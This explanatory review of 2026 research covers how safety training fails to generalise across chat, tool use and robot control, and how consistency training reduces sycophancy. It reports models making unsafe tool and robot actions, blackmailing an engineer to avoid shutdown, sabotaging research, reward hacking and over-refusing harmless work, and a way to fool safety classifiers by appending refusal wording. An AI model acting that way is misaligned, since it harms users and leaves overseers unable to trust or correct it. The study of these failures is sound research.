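Gupta and colleagues looked for an internal cause using the same kind of direction as Aziz and colleagues, computed from harmful and harmless chat prompts. They call a prompt's position along this direction the refusal signal. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call in all five. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time.

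They then reset the signal in each tool run to its value in the matching chat prompt. If the weakened signal were the only cause of the unsafe calls, this should have prevented all of them, but in four models it prevented only 13% to 34%. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls. In Llama the signal had barely weakened, so there was little to restore.

Most of the prevented calls disappeared because the model stopped calling tools, not because it made a safer call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal thus has more effect on whether a model calls a tool than on which call it makes. Refusal may also depend on other directions, layers or positions in the text, which resetting a single number would miss. The direction is also an imperfect measure, since removing it lowered refusal in chat for three models but raised it for Qwen and Gemma.

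A stronger signal does not solve the problem either. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

### From text to a robot

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for physical actions. They gave seven frontier models five hazardous tasks for a two-armed robot, including stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner and dropping a power bank into water. In the text versions, the models were asked either to give a user instructions or to describe their own plan as the robot's controller. In the control versions, they were asked to direct a simulated or real robot.

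| Interface | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Text, instructions for a user | 73% |
| Text, plan as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Writing a program for the simulated robot | 25% |
| Moving the simulated robot's grippers | 19% |
| Moving the real robot's grippers (six models, 612 trials) | 18% |

Three of the models also controlled the real robot by setting its joint angles. They refused in 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

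Some of the decline comes from poor perception. The most common problem in the transcripts was that a model misidentified an object and so never noticed the hazard. Perception doesn't explain all of the decline, because the simulated robot's controller still refused none of the trials with the can, the power bank or a screwdriver in a toaster when it received the same list of objects as in the text version. In text, the models had refused 172 of 210 such requests.

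In other runs, the models named the object but did not work out what would happen to it. Models complied with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raised these dangers in text. In three real trials, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll as a doll and stabbed it anyway. Sun and colleagues treat this as a failure of alignment because the model had refused the same act in text. But the doll is a debatable test of harm. Both Claude models agreed to the task every time a user asked for instructions, and about half of the refusals before the robot moved cited the possibility that the doll was a real infant.

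Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one wording per task, ran few trials for each combination of model and task, and had a language model label the simulated runs. The models may also have identified the tasks as possible tests, which would tend to raise refusal rates, so they might refuse even less often in real use.

### Refusing harmless requests

Models also refuse requests that only resemble harmful ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 systems in which those with higher safety scores usually refused more harmless prompts too, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings.

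The measured rate of unnecessary refusals depends on the prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six commercial models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an established set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but 15.2% to 45.2% in the newer and harder FalseReject. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three open-weight models refused only 2.3% to 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from real users, and some of those refusals may have been justified. Unnecessary refusals are therefore concentrated around sensitive subjects.

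*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to the composition of the training data. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "create a video". Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model learns to associate the harmless parts with refusing too. These parts are spurious features, like the background in photographs of cows.

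To test this, Xue and colleagues rewrote harmful training requests to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. A version of Llama 3 without refusal training refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included harmless examples, it refused 71% of the rewritten requests, or 45% when their wording was much further from the original.

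The kind of harmless data mattered more than the amount. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when about 22,000 general examples were added to its safety training, but only 1% when the added data was 248 examples built from the rewritten requests. Refusals on a difficult set of harmless but sensitive prompts fell from almost 100% to 59%. Protection weakened slightly, with compliance on three sets of harmful prompts rising from 0–1.4% to 2–8%.

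A model can also refuse unnecessarily in one language but not in another. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, which suggests it was responding to particular English wording.

For agents, refusal is hard to distinguish from inability, since both leave the task undone. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using 1,000 groups of tasks that share the same tools and workflow. Each group includes a task that looks risky but is authorised, and one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 99.9% and 40.4%.

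Lack of ability does not seem to be the main reason agents fail to complete authorised tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of them, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%. But the uncensored version acted safely in only 66.4% of the unauthorised tasks, down from 97.4%. Removing caution across the board therefore reduces one error but increases the other, whereas developers want agents to be cautious only when a task is unauthorised. Yang and colleagues came closer to this by adding a small module that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten systems, the module raised completion of authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on unauthorised tasks by an average of 5.4 points.

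### Classifiers that trust the wording of a refusal

Many developers add a separate classifier that checks a model's responses for harmful content. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that these classifiers can also learn a shortcut, treating the wording of a refusal as a sign that a response is harmless. In WildGuardMix, a common training set for them, all 10,651 responses to harmful prompts that contain a refusal are labeled "unharmful". In another set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". Training on such data does little to teach a classifier to distinguish the wording of a refusal from the absence of harmful content.

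Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers on harmful responses with and without an added refusal sentence, which should not change the verdict because the harmful content remains. For the classifier trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three refusal sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful in 37.7% of cases, while neutral sentences did so in only 0.7%. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe responses, including explanations and redirections, changed their verdict in about 5% of cases, hardly more than with neutral sentences. The classifiers also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that the training data caused the difference. Suppressing a small set of internal components in seven of the classifiers cut the average rate of these changes from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on normal accuracy.

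### A harder function to learn

Missing coverage explains much of the evidence so far. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour can also be inherently harder to generalise. An agent that can do many tasks has in effect learned to map a task description to a way of carrying out the task. If the right behaviour changes sharply between similar tasks, the agent can learn less about one task from examples of another.

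The *Lipschitz constant* of a function measures this sharpness as the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If moving a drone's destination by one metre shifts its best route by at most two metres, the constant is 2. If a building is in the way, moving the destination by a metre may switch the best route from the left side of the building to the right, so the constant becomes much larger.

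Slutzky and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a standard problem in control theory. A system's next state depends linearly on its current state, the controller's action and outside disturbances. The task sets the penalty for each deviation from the desired state. An ordinary controller minimises the expected penalty when disturbances are random and average zero. A safe controller minimises the penalty under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Under certain conditions, the Lipschitz constant of the map from tasks to safe controllers is at least some multiple, which can be arbitrarily large, of the constant for ordinary controllers.

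The multiple is largest for systems that settle quickly on their own. The ordinary controller has little to do in these systems on any task, so it barely changes between tasks, while the safe controller can still change considerably. For one set of systems in the paper, the guaranteed multiple is about 4.9 if at most 5% of the state carries over from one step to the next. If up to 30% carries over, it is about 0.8, which is below 1 and so doesn't guarantee that the safe map has the larger constant. In simulations, the safe map had the larger constant throughout, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

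The theorem is about the Lipschitz constant, not generalisation itself, so the researchers also ran experiments. In each experiment, they trained a student network to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and compared the student's errors on familiar and new tasks.

In the first experiment, students flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden zones, and another planned for the worst gusts up to a set strength. The students trained on 30 targets and were tested on ten new ones. The error in the table is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action.

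| Teacher | Error on familiar targets | Error on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Avoids forbidden zones | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Prepares for gusts | 0.007% | 1.9% |

In the second experiment, a small Llama model learned to do office work in customer-management software by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning about invalid phone numbers. The student trained on 24 types of task and was also tested on six new ones. When it learned from the safe teacher, its actions differed from the teacher's 16.5% of the time on familiar types and 25.9% on new ones. When it learned from the other teacher, the figures were 15.8% and 16.9%.

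The office experiment is weaker evidence for inherent difficulty than it may seem. The safe teacher had the rules in its prompt, but the student had to infer them from examples, so the student lacked information as well as having a harder function to learn. The score also required an exact match with the teacher's action, so a sensible warning in different words would presumably count as an error. In both experiments, an action that differs from a safe teacher's isn't necessarily unsafe.

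### Coverage or difficulty

The two explanations predict different results from adding more training tasks. If coverage is the main problem, a moderate number of examples of the missing kind should close most of the gap. If safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalise, more tasks should still help, but a gap between safe and ordinary performance should remain until the training tasks are very closely spaced.

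Suppose a student handles each new task by copying the solution to the nearest training task. Its error is then at most the Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two tasks. If the constant is three times as large for safe behaviour, the training tasks must be three times as close together to give the same error bound. That takes nine times as many tasks if they vary in two dimensions, and about 59,000 times as many if they vary in ten.

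Slutzky and colleagues' control problem shows some of this pattern. With 800 training tasks, the error on new tasks was 40% for safe control and 0.34% for ordinary control. With 64,000 tasks, the errors were 13% and 0.14%. The larger experiment also gave the student more direct information about each controller, so the number of tasks was not the only change. The error for safe control was still about 90 times the error for ordinary control. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that training on more tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them.

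The evidence on refusals fits the coverage explanation better. Xue and colleagues needed only 248 well-chosen examples to eliminate most refusals of mathematics problems, and Aziz and colleagues improved refusal in a new language with 64 examples. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which provides refusal training data in 12 European languages, reports more mixed results. Large models kept strong safety behaviour across the languages with little loss of performance, but smaller ones struggled, especially in languages with less data.

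Adding safety examples for new formats and tasks can also damage other abilities. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model whose score on multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17% after fine-tuning on safety examples for agents, because it had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls in general. This result, like the mathematics refusals, suggests that new examples of refusal need matching examples of when to act. Other approaches try to avoid collecting examples for every format, either through consistency training or by teaching a model the values behind the rules.

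For some agent tasks, the text may not contain the information a model needs to judge whether an action is harmful. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that this depends on the authority the user granted, which the model cannot see, and recommends enforcing permissions outside the model. If two tasks look identical to the model but only one is authorised, no number of training examples can teach it to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the information is sometimes available, since their agents could often find the relevant evidence while carrying out the task.

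Coverage and difficulty can also both contribute to the gap, because a sharper function needs denser coverage. Neither the quadcopter nor the office experiment varied the number of training tasks, so neither shows how quickly the gap would close with more tasks. A more direct test would add tasks while keeping the model, the teachers and the amount of data per task fixed.

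## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues

When developers know that a change to a prompt should not matter, they can train a model to respond the same way with and without it. This is called *consistency training*, and it resembles adding rotated copies of pictures to an image model's training data. The main difference is that the training target is the model's own response to the unaltered prompt rather than a label from a person.

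### One question, with and without a cue

Suppose a user asks for the product of −8 and −4 and offers four options: (A) −4, (B) 4, (C) 32 and (D) −32. The model answers C. Another user asks the same question but starts with "I believe the answer is B", and the model answers B. The added sentence is a *cue*, because it points to an option without giving valid evidence for it. If f(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, and g adds the cue to the prompt, this sycophantic answer violates f(g(x)) = f(x).

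Answering D to every question would also satisfy that equation, so Pres and colleagues recommend optimising consistency together with an ordinary measure of performance.

### What each method matches

Four methods compare the cued prompt with the clean one, which has no cue, at different points in the model's processing.

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) matches the output text. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced it in three steps:

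1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its response, including any reasoning.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, so that the cue is sometimes right but does not predict the answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response when it reads the cued prompt.

The loss is −log p(y | cued prompt), where y is the saved response. In the example, the model learns to answer C even after reading "I believe the answer is B".

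*Activation consistency training* (ACT) matches the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. At each token, which is a word or part of a word, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, minimise the average of

‖h(cued) − h₀(clean)‖²

over layers and tokens, where h is an activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the matching activation in the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the stretch of text that ends both prompts, because training on every token proved unstable. If the cue comes first, that stretch is the entire question. If the cue comes last, there is almost nothing left to match.

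*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces *attention consistency training* (AttCT), which matches a model's attention patterns on prompts with and without a cue. As the model processes a token, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the text so far, and a cue can draw some of this weight away from the question. AttCT penalises the difference between the clean and cued distributions, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and averaged over heads, tokens and layers.

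*Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) matches only how often the model gives the cued answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample 128 responses to each prompt. If p is the share of responses that choose the cued option when the cue is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent, each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

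r = −(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response chooses the cued option and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model answers B 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. A response that chooses B then earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes B less common until the two rates match, at which point every reward is zero.

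### Resistance to wrong cues

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 with suggested answers as the only type of cue. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On new sets of questions, the effect of a suggested answer fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Across eight types of cue absent from training, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers without any cues reduced the two effects only to 16 and 38 points, so most of the improvement came from pairing cued prompts with answers the model gave without cues.

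The transfer was uneven. The effect of a worked example with a wrong answer fell from 36 points to 10, but the effect of an argument for a wrong option fell only from 67 to 59. The model remained almost as sensitive to the order of two options as before, perhaps because there was no added text to ignore. Training with 64 paraphrases of the cue reduced the average effect of new cue types by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording.

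Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a clean prompt, saved its activations, and used them to replace those for the cued prompt at every layer and every prompt token. The model resisted the cue 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing activations at a single layer gave 65%.

They then trained five models and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy without a cue.

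| Model | Original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

ACT and BCT worked about equally well. For Gemma 2 2B, ACT achieved only about two fifths of the improvement that copying the activations had produced, so training fell well short of full invariance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most cues before training, improved the least.

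The two methods differed much more on harmful requests with added text meant to get around refusal training. Averaged over two test sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 57.5% of these requests before training, 38.1% after ACT and 5.7% after BCT. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful than ACT did. It answered 93.8% of these before training, 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT. The training data contained only requests that the model should refuse, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the unnecessary refusals. Xue and colleagues' results on refusal training support this.

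Consistency training can also affect behaviour it did not target. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT to refuse disguised harmful requests. The training reduced sycophancy, cutting the effect of suggested answers to 42% of its original size, but it did not reduce compliance with harmful requests, which was 49% before and 51% after. When they instead used BCT to keep the model calm after repeated rejection by the user, its compliance with harmful requests rose to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

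### Following a cue without mentioning it

As a side effect, BCT discourages the model from mentioning the cue, even when the cue still influences its answer. BCT trains the model to reproduce the response saved from the clean prompt. That response cannot mention the cue, because the clean prompt did not contain one. Counting answers does not detect this effect.

Imran and colleagues looked at questions where adding a cue switched the model's answer to the cued option, and checked whether the response referred to the cue. After BCT, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B referred to it much less often, both for the trained cue and, on average, for new ones. Training on two copies of the clean prompt did not have this effect. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out what influenced it would find less evidence after BCT.

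RMCT's reward depends only on the chosen answer, and it largely preserved mentions of the cues, except for GPT-OSS-20B on the trained cue. The count included even indirect references that a reader unaware of the cue might miss.

RMCT reduced cue following with as few as 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000. But RMCT sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or about 16,000 responses for 64 questions, so it needed fewer questions and more computation.

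### Correct cues lose influence too

These tests of sycophancy used only cues that pointed to wrong answers, so a model that ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score, even though users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used all four methods to train Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions, always putting the cue before the question. They also tested the models with correct cues, cues in new positions and new types of cue. The models were asked for a single letter without any reasoning.

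The first test measured resistance to wrong cues. The table shows how often a wrong cue changed an answer the model had got right without it.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cue types | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cue types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

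All four methods worked on the trained cue but had a weaker effect on new types of cue. RMCT appears to transfer best, but its results on Gemma are partly misleading because the trained model answered D on 54% of questions that had no cue. A model that favours D will seldom follow a cue to A, B or C, even if it hasn't learned to ignore cues. At higher learning rates, RMCT made Gemma give the same letter almost every time, which is the trivial kind of consistency described earlier. On Llama, RMCT still transferred clearly better than the other methods after an adjustment for preferred letters.

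To test selectivity, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They added a cue before the options that pointed to either the correct option or another wrong one. The original models followed correct cues on 58% to 66% of these questions and wrong cues on 56% to 59%. After training, Gemma followed correct cues 6% to 12% of the time and wrong cues 4% to 8%, depending on the method. For Llama, the ranges were 5% to 24% and 5% to 17%. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of cue by almost the same amount.

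The training objective produces this result because the target comes from the clean prompt, so it is the same whichever option the cue points to. If the model answers A to the multiplication question without a cue, and a user then suggests C, the correct answer, BCT trains the model to keep answering A. The cue was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, and the saved answer disagreed with it in 144 of those for Gemma and 114 for Llama. ACT, AttCT and RMCT also reach their minimum loss or matching rate when the cue has no effect, and their objectives don't depend on which answer is correct.

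Whether this is a fault depends on how often the user's suggestions are right. Suppose that without a cue the model gives C a probability of 40%, B 30%, A 20% and D 10%, and a user who is right 80% of the time suggests B. If the user's mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 84%. If the user is right only 25% of the time, the suggestion is no better than a random letter and the probabilities should not change. Consistency training in effect treats every suggestion as a random letter. That was roughly true of the training data, where about 20% of the cues were correct, but it would not be true of a user who knows the subject.

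Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its targets. One version calculated the targets with Bayes' rule, as if the cue were right 80% of the time. Another used the correct labels to keep the model's correct answers, replace its wrong answers when the cue was right, and drop the remaining questions. Both versions preserved more of the cues' influence than ordinary BCT did, whether the cues were correct or wrong. On Gemma, correct cues lost 1.45 times as much influence as wrong ones with the Bayesian targets, 1.06 times as much with the labels, and 1.26 times as much with ordinary BCT. All three ratios exceeded the maximum of 0.5 that Gupta and colleagues had set for selectivity.

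This failure may reflect how hard the task is. Correct and wrong cues had the same wording, so the model could tell them apart only by using its own knowledge of the question. It would have to learn to rely on a suggestion when its own answer was doubtful and to resist the suggestion otherwise.

The models were small, and BCT and RMCT were designed for answers with reasoning. However, Gupta and colleagues cite a similar result in larger models. Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two reasoning models with 32 billion weights on a target equivalent to BCT's, and the models became less likely to agree with users who suggested the correct answer.

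### Cues in other positions

Gupta and colleagues also moved the cue to different places in the prompt. The table shows how much of each model's tendency to follow wrong cues disappeared after training. A negative figure means the tendency grew.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
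| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Most of the benefit disappeared when the cue came after the options, except with RMCT on Llama. Gemma's RMCT figures are again due in large part to its preference for D. After correcting for that preference, RMCT removed 18% of cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end. BCT removed more under the same correction.

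The pattern held even after accounting for late cues being stronger before training. Among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. New wordings in a position used in training also lost about as much influence as the trained wordings. The models had learned to ignore suggestions in roughly the position where they appeared during training, much as a classifier trained on slightly tilted images may fail on images tilted further.

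One possible reason is that these models process each token using only the text before it. A cue at the start can affect how the model processes the whole question, and training can correct that effect. The same correction would not help with a cue placed after the options, because the model has already processed the question and options before it reaches the cue.

The internal evidence fits this explanation, at least for ACT and AttCT. In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues had identified a small circuit of attention heads that carries a cue's influence. Some of these heads attend to the cued letter when the model is about to answer, and others pass the effect on to the answer. After training, resetting the circuit's heads to their values for the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and method, compared with 65% and 82% of errors in the original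 models. This suggests that training did not remove the circuit. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

They also copied the trained attention weights into the original models, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to reduce what reaches the circuit but leave it working, and a cue that reaches it by another route can still change the answer.

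### Models that already misbehave

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They produced 108 models by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in controlled ways, then applied seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT.

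Some of the models had learned *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. ACT reduced the rate of reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points and BCT by 49. Both methods also reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, by about 17 points. But sycophancy rose by an average of 19 points with ACT and 10 with BCT. It rose less reliably with BCT, falling in seven of the 20 runs.

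Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how consistent each behaviour already was. The sycophantic models followed a rigid template of validation and praise, so agreement between responses reinforced it. Reward hacking took many forms, such as repeating a question to inflate a count or guessing the test cases, and was easier to disrupt. They found that a small and a large model's responses to the same prompts differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

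BCT trains a model to respond to altered prompts as it already responds to clean ones, so it can reduce or increase misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves on 60% of altered prompts and 10% of clean ones, training lowers the 60% towards 10%. If it misbehaves on 80% of clean prompts instead, training raises the 60% towards 80%. The sycophantic models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, so the saved responses contained the sycophancy that BCT was supposed to remove. Irpan and colleagues got opposite results because they started from ordinary models that were seldom sycophantic without a cue.

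The explanation is less certain for the other methods. Africa and Mani also fine-tuned models on their own most likely response to each prompt, without enforcing consistency. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, so some of the methods' improvement may come from retraining on the model's own output. It left sycophancy almost unchanged, which suggests that the methods' selection and scoring steps caused the increase in sycophancy. The comparison between a small and a large model is also only indirect evidence about how stable a behaviour is across prompts.

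Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 20 points in Llama base models but hardly changed it in the versions already tuned to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards. Irpan and colleagues took a similar precaution for harmful requests by training only on those that the model refused in their plain form.

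### The case for consistency training

Consistency training avoids a common weakness of fixed datasets, whose target answers go out of date. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers the much older GPT-3.5 had given to the sycophancy questions, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it resisted fewer cues than before. With BCT, which used Gemini's own answers, accuracy was 89.1%. If developers change their guidelines and retrain the model, they can also generate new targets without rewriting the dataset.

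Fresh training responses mattered less for refusals. After fine-tuning on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only one generation older, the model complied with more harmful requests than it did after BCT, but it also answered more harmless ones. Somewhat dated responses may therefore be good enough when the older model is nearly as capable.

The accuracy results suggest that training a model to disregard part of a prompt need not make it much worse at reading the rest. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points in Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiments and fell by at most five in Gupta and colleagues' main test. However, Gemma lost about eight points on a separate MMLU evaluation after BCT, and exam scores would not reflect Gemini 2.5 Flash's extra refusals.

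Varying the position of cues in training partly answers the objection that BCT's effect depends on where the cue appears. The original BCT recipe already placed cues in different parts of the prompt. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, BCT also worked on cues at the end, for both models, but on Llama the benefit for cues at the start fell by half. BCT also depended less on position when the loss was calculated only on the response and not on the prompt, even though every training cue came at the start. The narrow effect therefore depends on how the loss is calculated as well as on which cue positions the training data covers.

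Neither change made BCT selective. On Llama, training with varied positions reduced the influence of correct cues more than any other BCT variant did, since the model now ignored them in more places. A different objective may do better. Gupta and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with cues that were correct half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not they matched the cue. Those models still performed well when the cue was right. But this training requires known correct answers, which consistency training does not.

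## How far alignment training reaches beyond its own settings

Consistency training requires developers to specify which change should not affect the model's behavior, and its effect extends little beyond cues like those in its training data. Some developers instead try to teach a model general values, such as honesty or acceptance of human oversight, and hope that it will apply them in situations they did not specify. Researchers check this by testing the model in settings increasingly unlike its training data. They might start with questions like those in training, then try ordinary chat, and then tasks in which the model acts through software tools.

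### Documents about AIs behaving well or badly

Language models learn from text that includes many stories and essays about AIs deceiving or overpowering people. The hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment* is that a model learns from this text how AIs are expected to behave and then behaves that way. Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026 by adding synthetic documents about AIs to pretraining and midtraining. On multiple-choice questions about AIs tempted to misbehave, models trained on documents about misbehaving AIs chose the better action about 60% of the time, compared with about 75% for models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

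In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect lasts through later training and extends to more realistic tasks. They started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which an AI chooses a good action, and another on 230,000 in which an AI chooses a bad one. The third skipped this stage. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

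All three versions then went through the same reasoning training on mathematics, code and other questions. The team left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

| Test | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to generate the documents | Clear, with good-AI documents best and bad-AI documents worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | Same order, smaller gap |
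| Seven chat tests | Good and bad documents similar on five, each ahead on one |
| Agent tasks | No significant difference on average |

In chat, the version trained on good-AI documents did better than the bad-AI version in a blackmail scenario but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the version without documents on every chat test, possibly because any document about alignment made the subject more prominent for the model, however the AI in it behaved. In the agent tasks, the good-AI version was the best of the three at avoiding collusion and falsified logs but the worst at honestly checking long documents.

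These results limit Tice and colleagues' finding without overturning it. Korbak and colleagues reproduced the gap on the original questions, although it was smaller and all three versions scored much higher. Beyond those questions, further reasoning training changed behaviour more than the documents had. The experiment covers one model and one kind of document. The team notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the documents might have a more lasting effect if they were introduced earlier, in pretraining.

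### Advice, principles and stories

Anthropic has had more success with a different mix of training material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The Claude 4 models sometimes did this. The team thinks the main cause was that nearly all of these models' safety training consisted of chat without tools, so in other settings they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in stories. In one sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

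The team then trained Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over dilemmas about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
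| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | About 3 million | 19% |

The advice data were much less like the test than the other datasets were, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, without tools. Yet this small dataset worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of test-like dilemmas.

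Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

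Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

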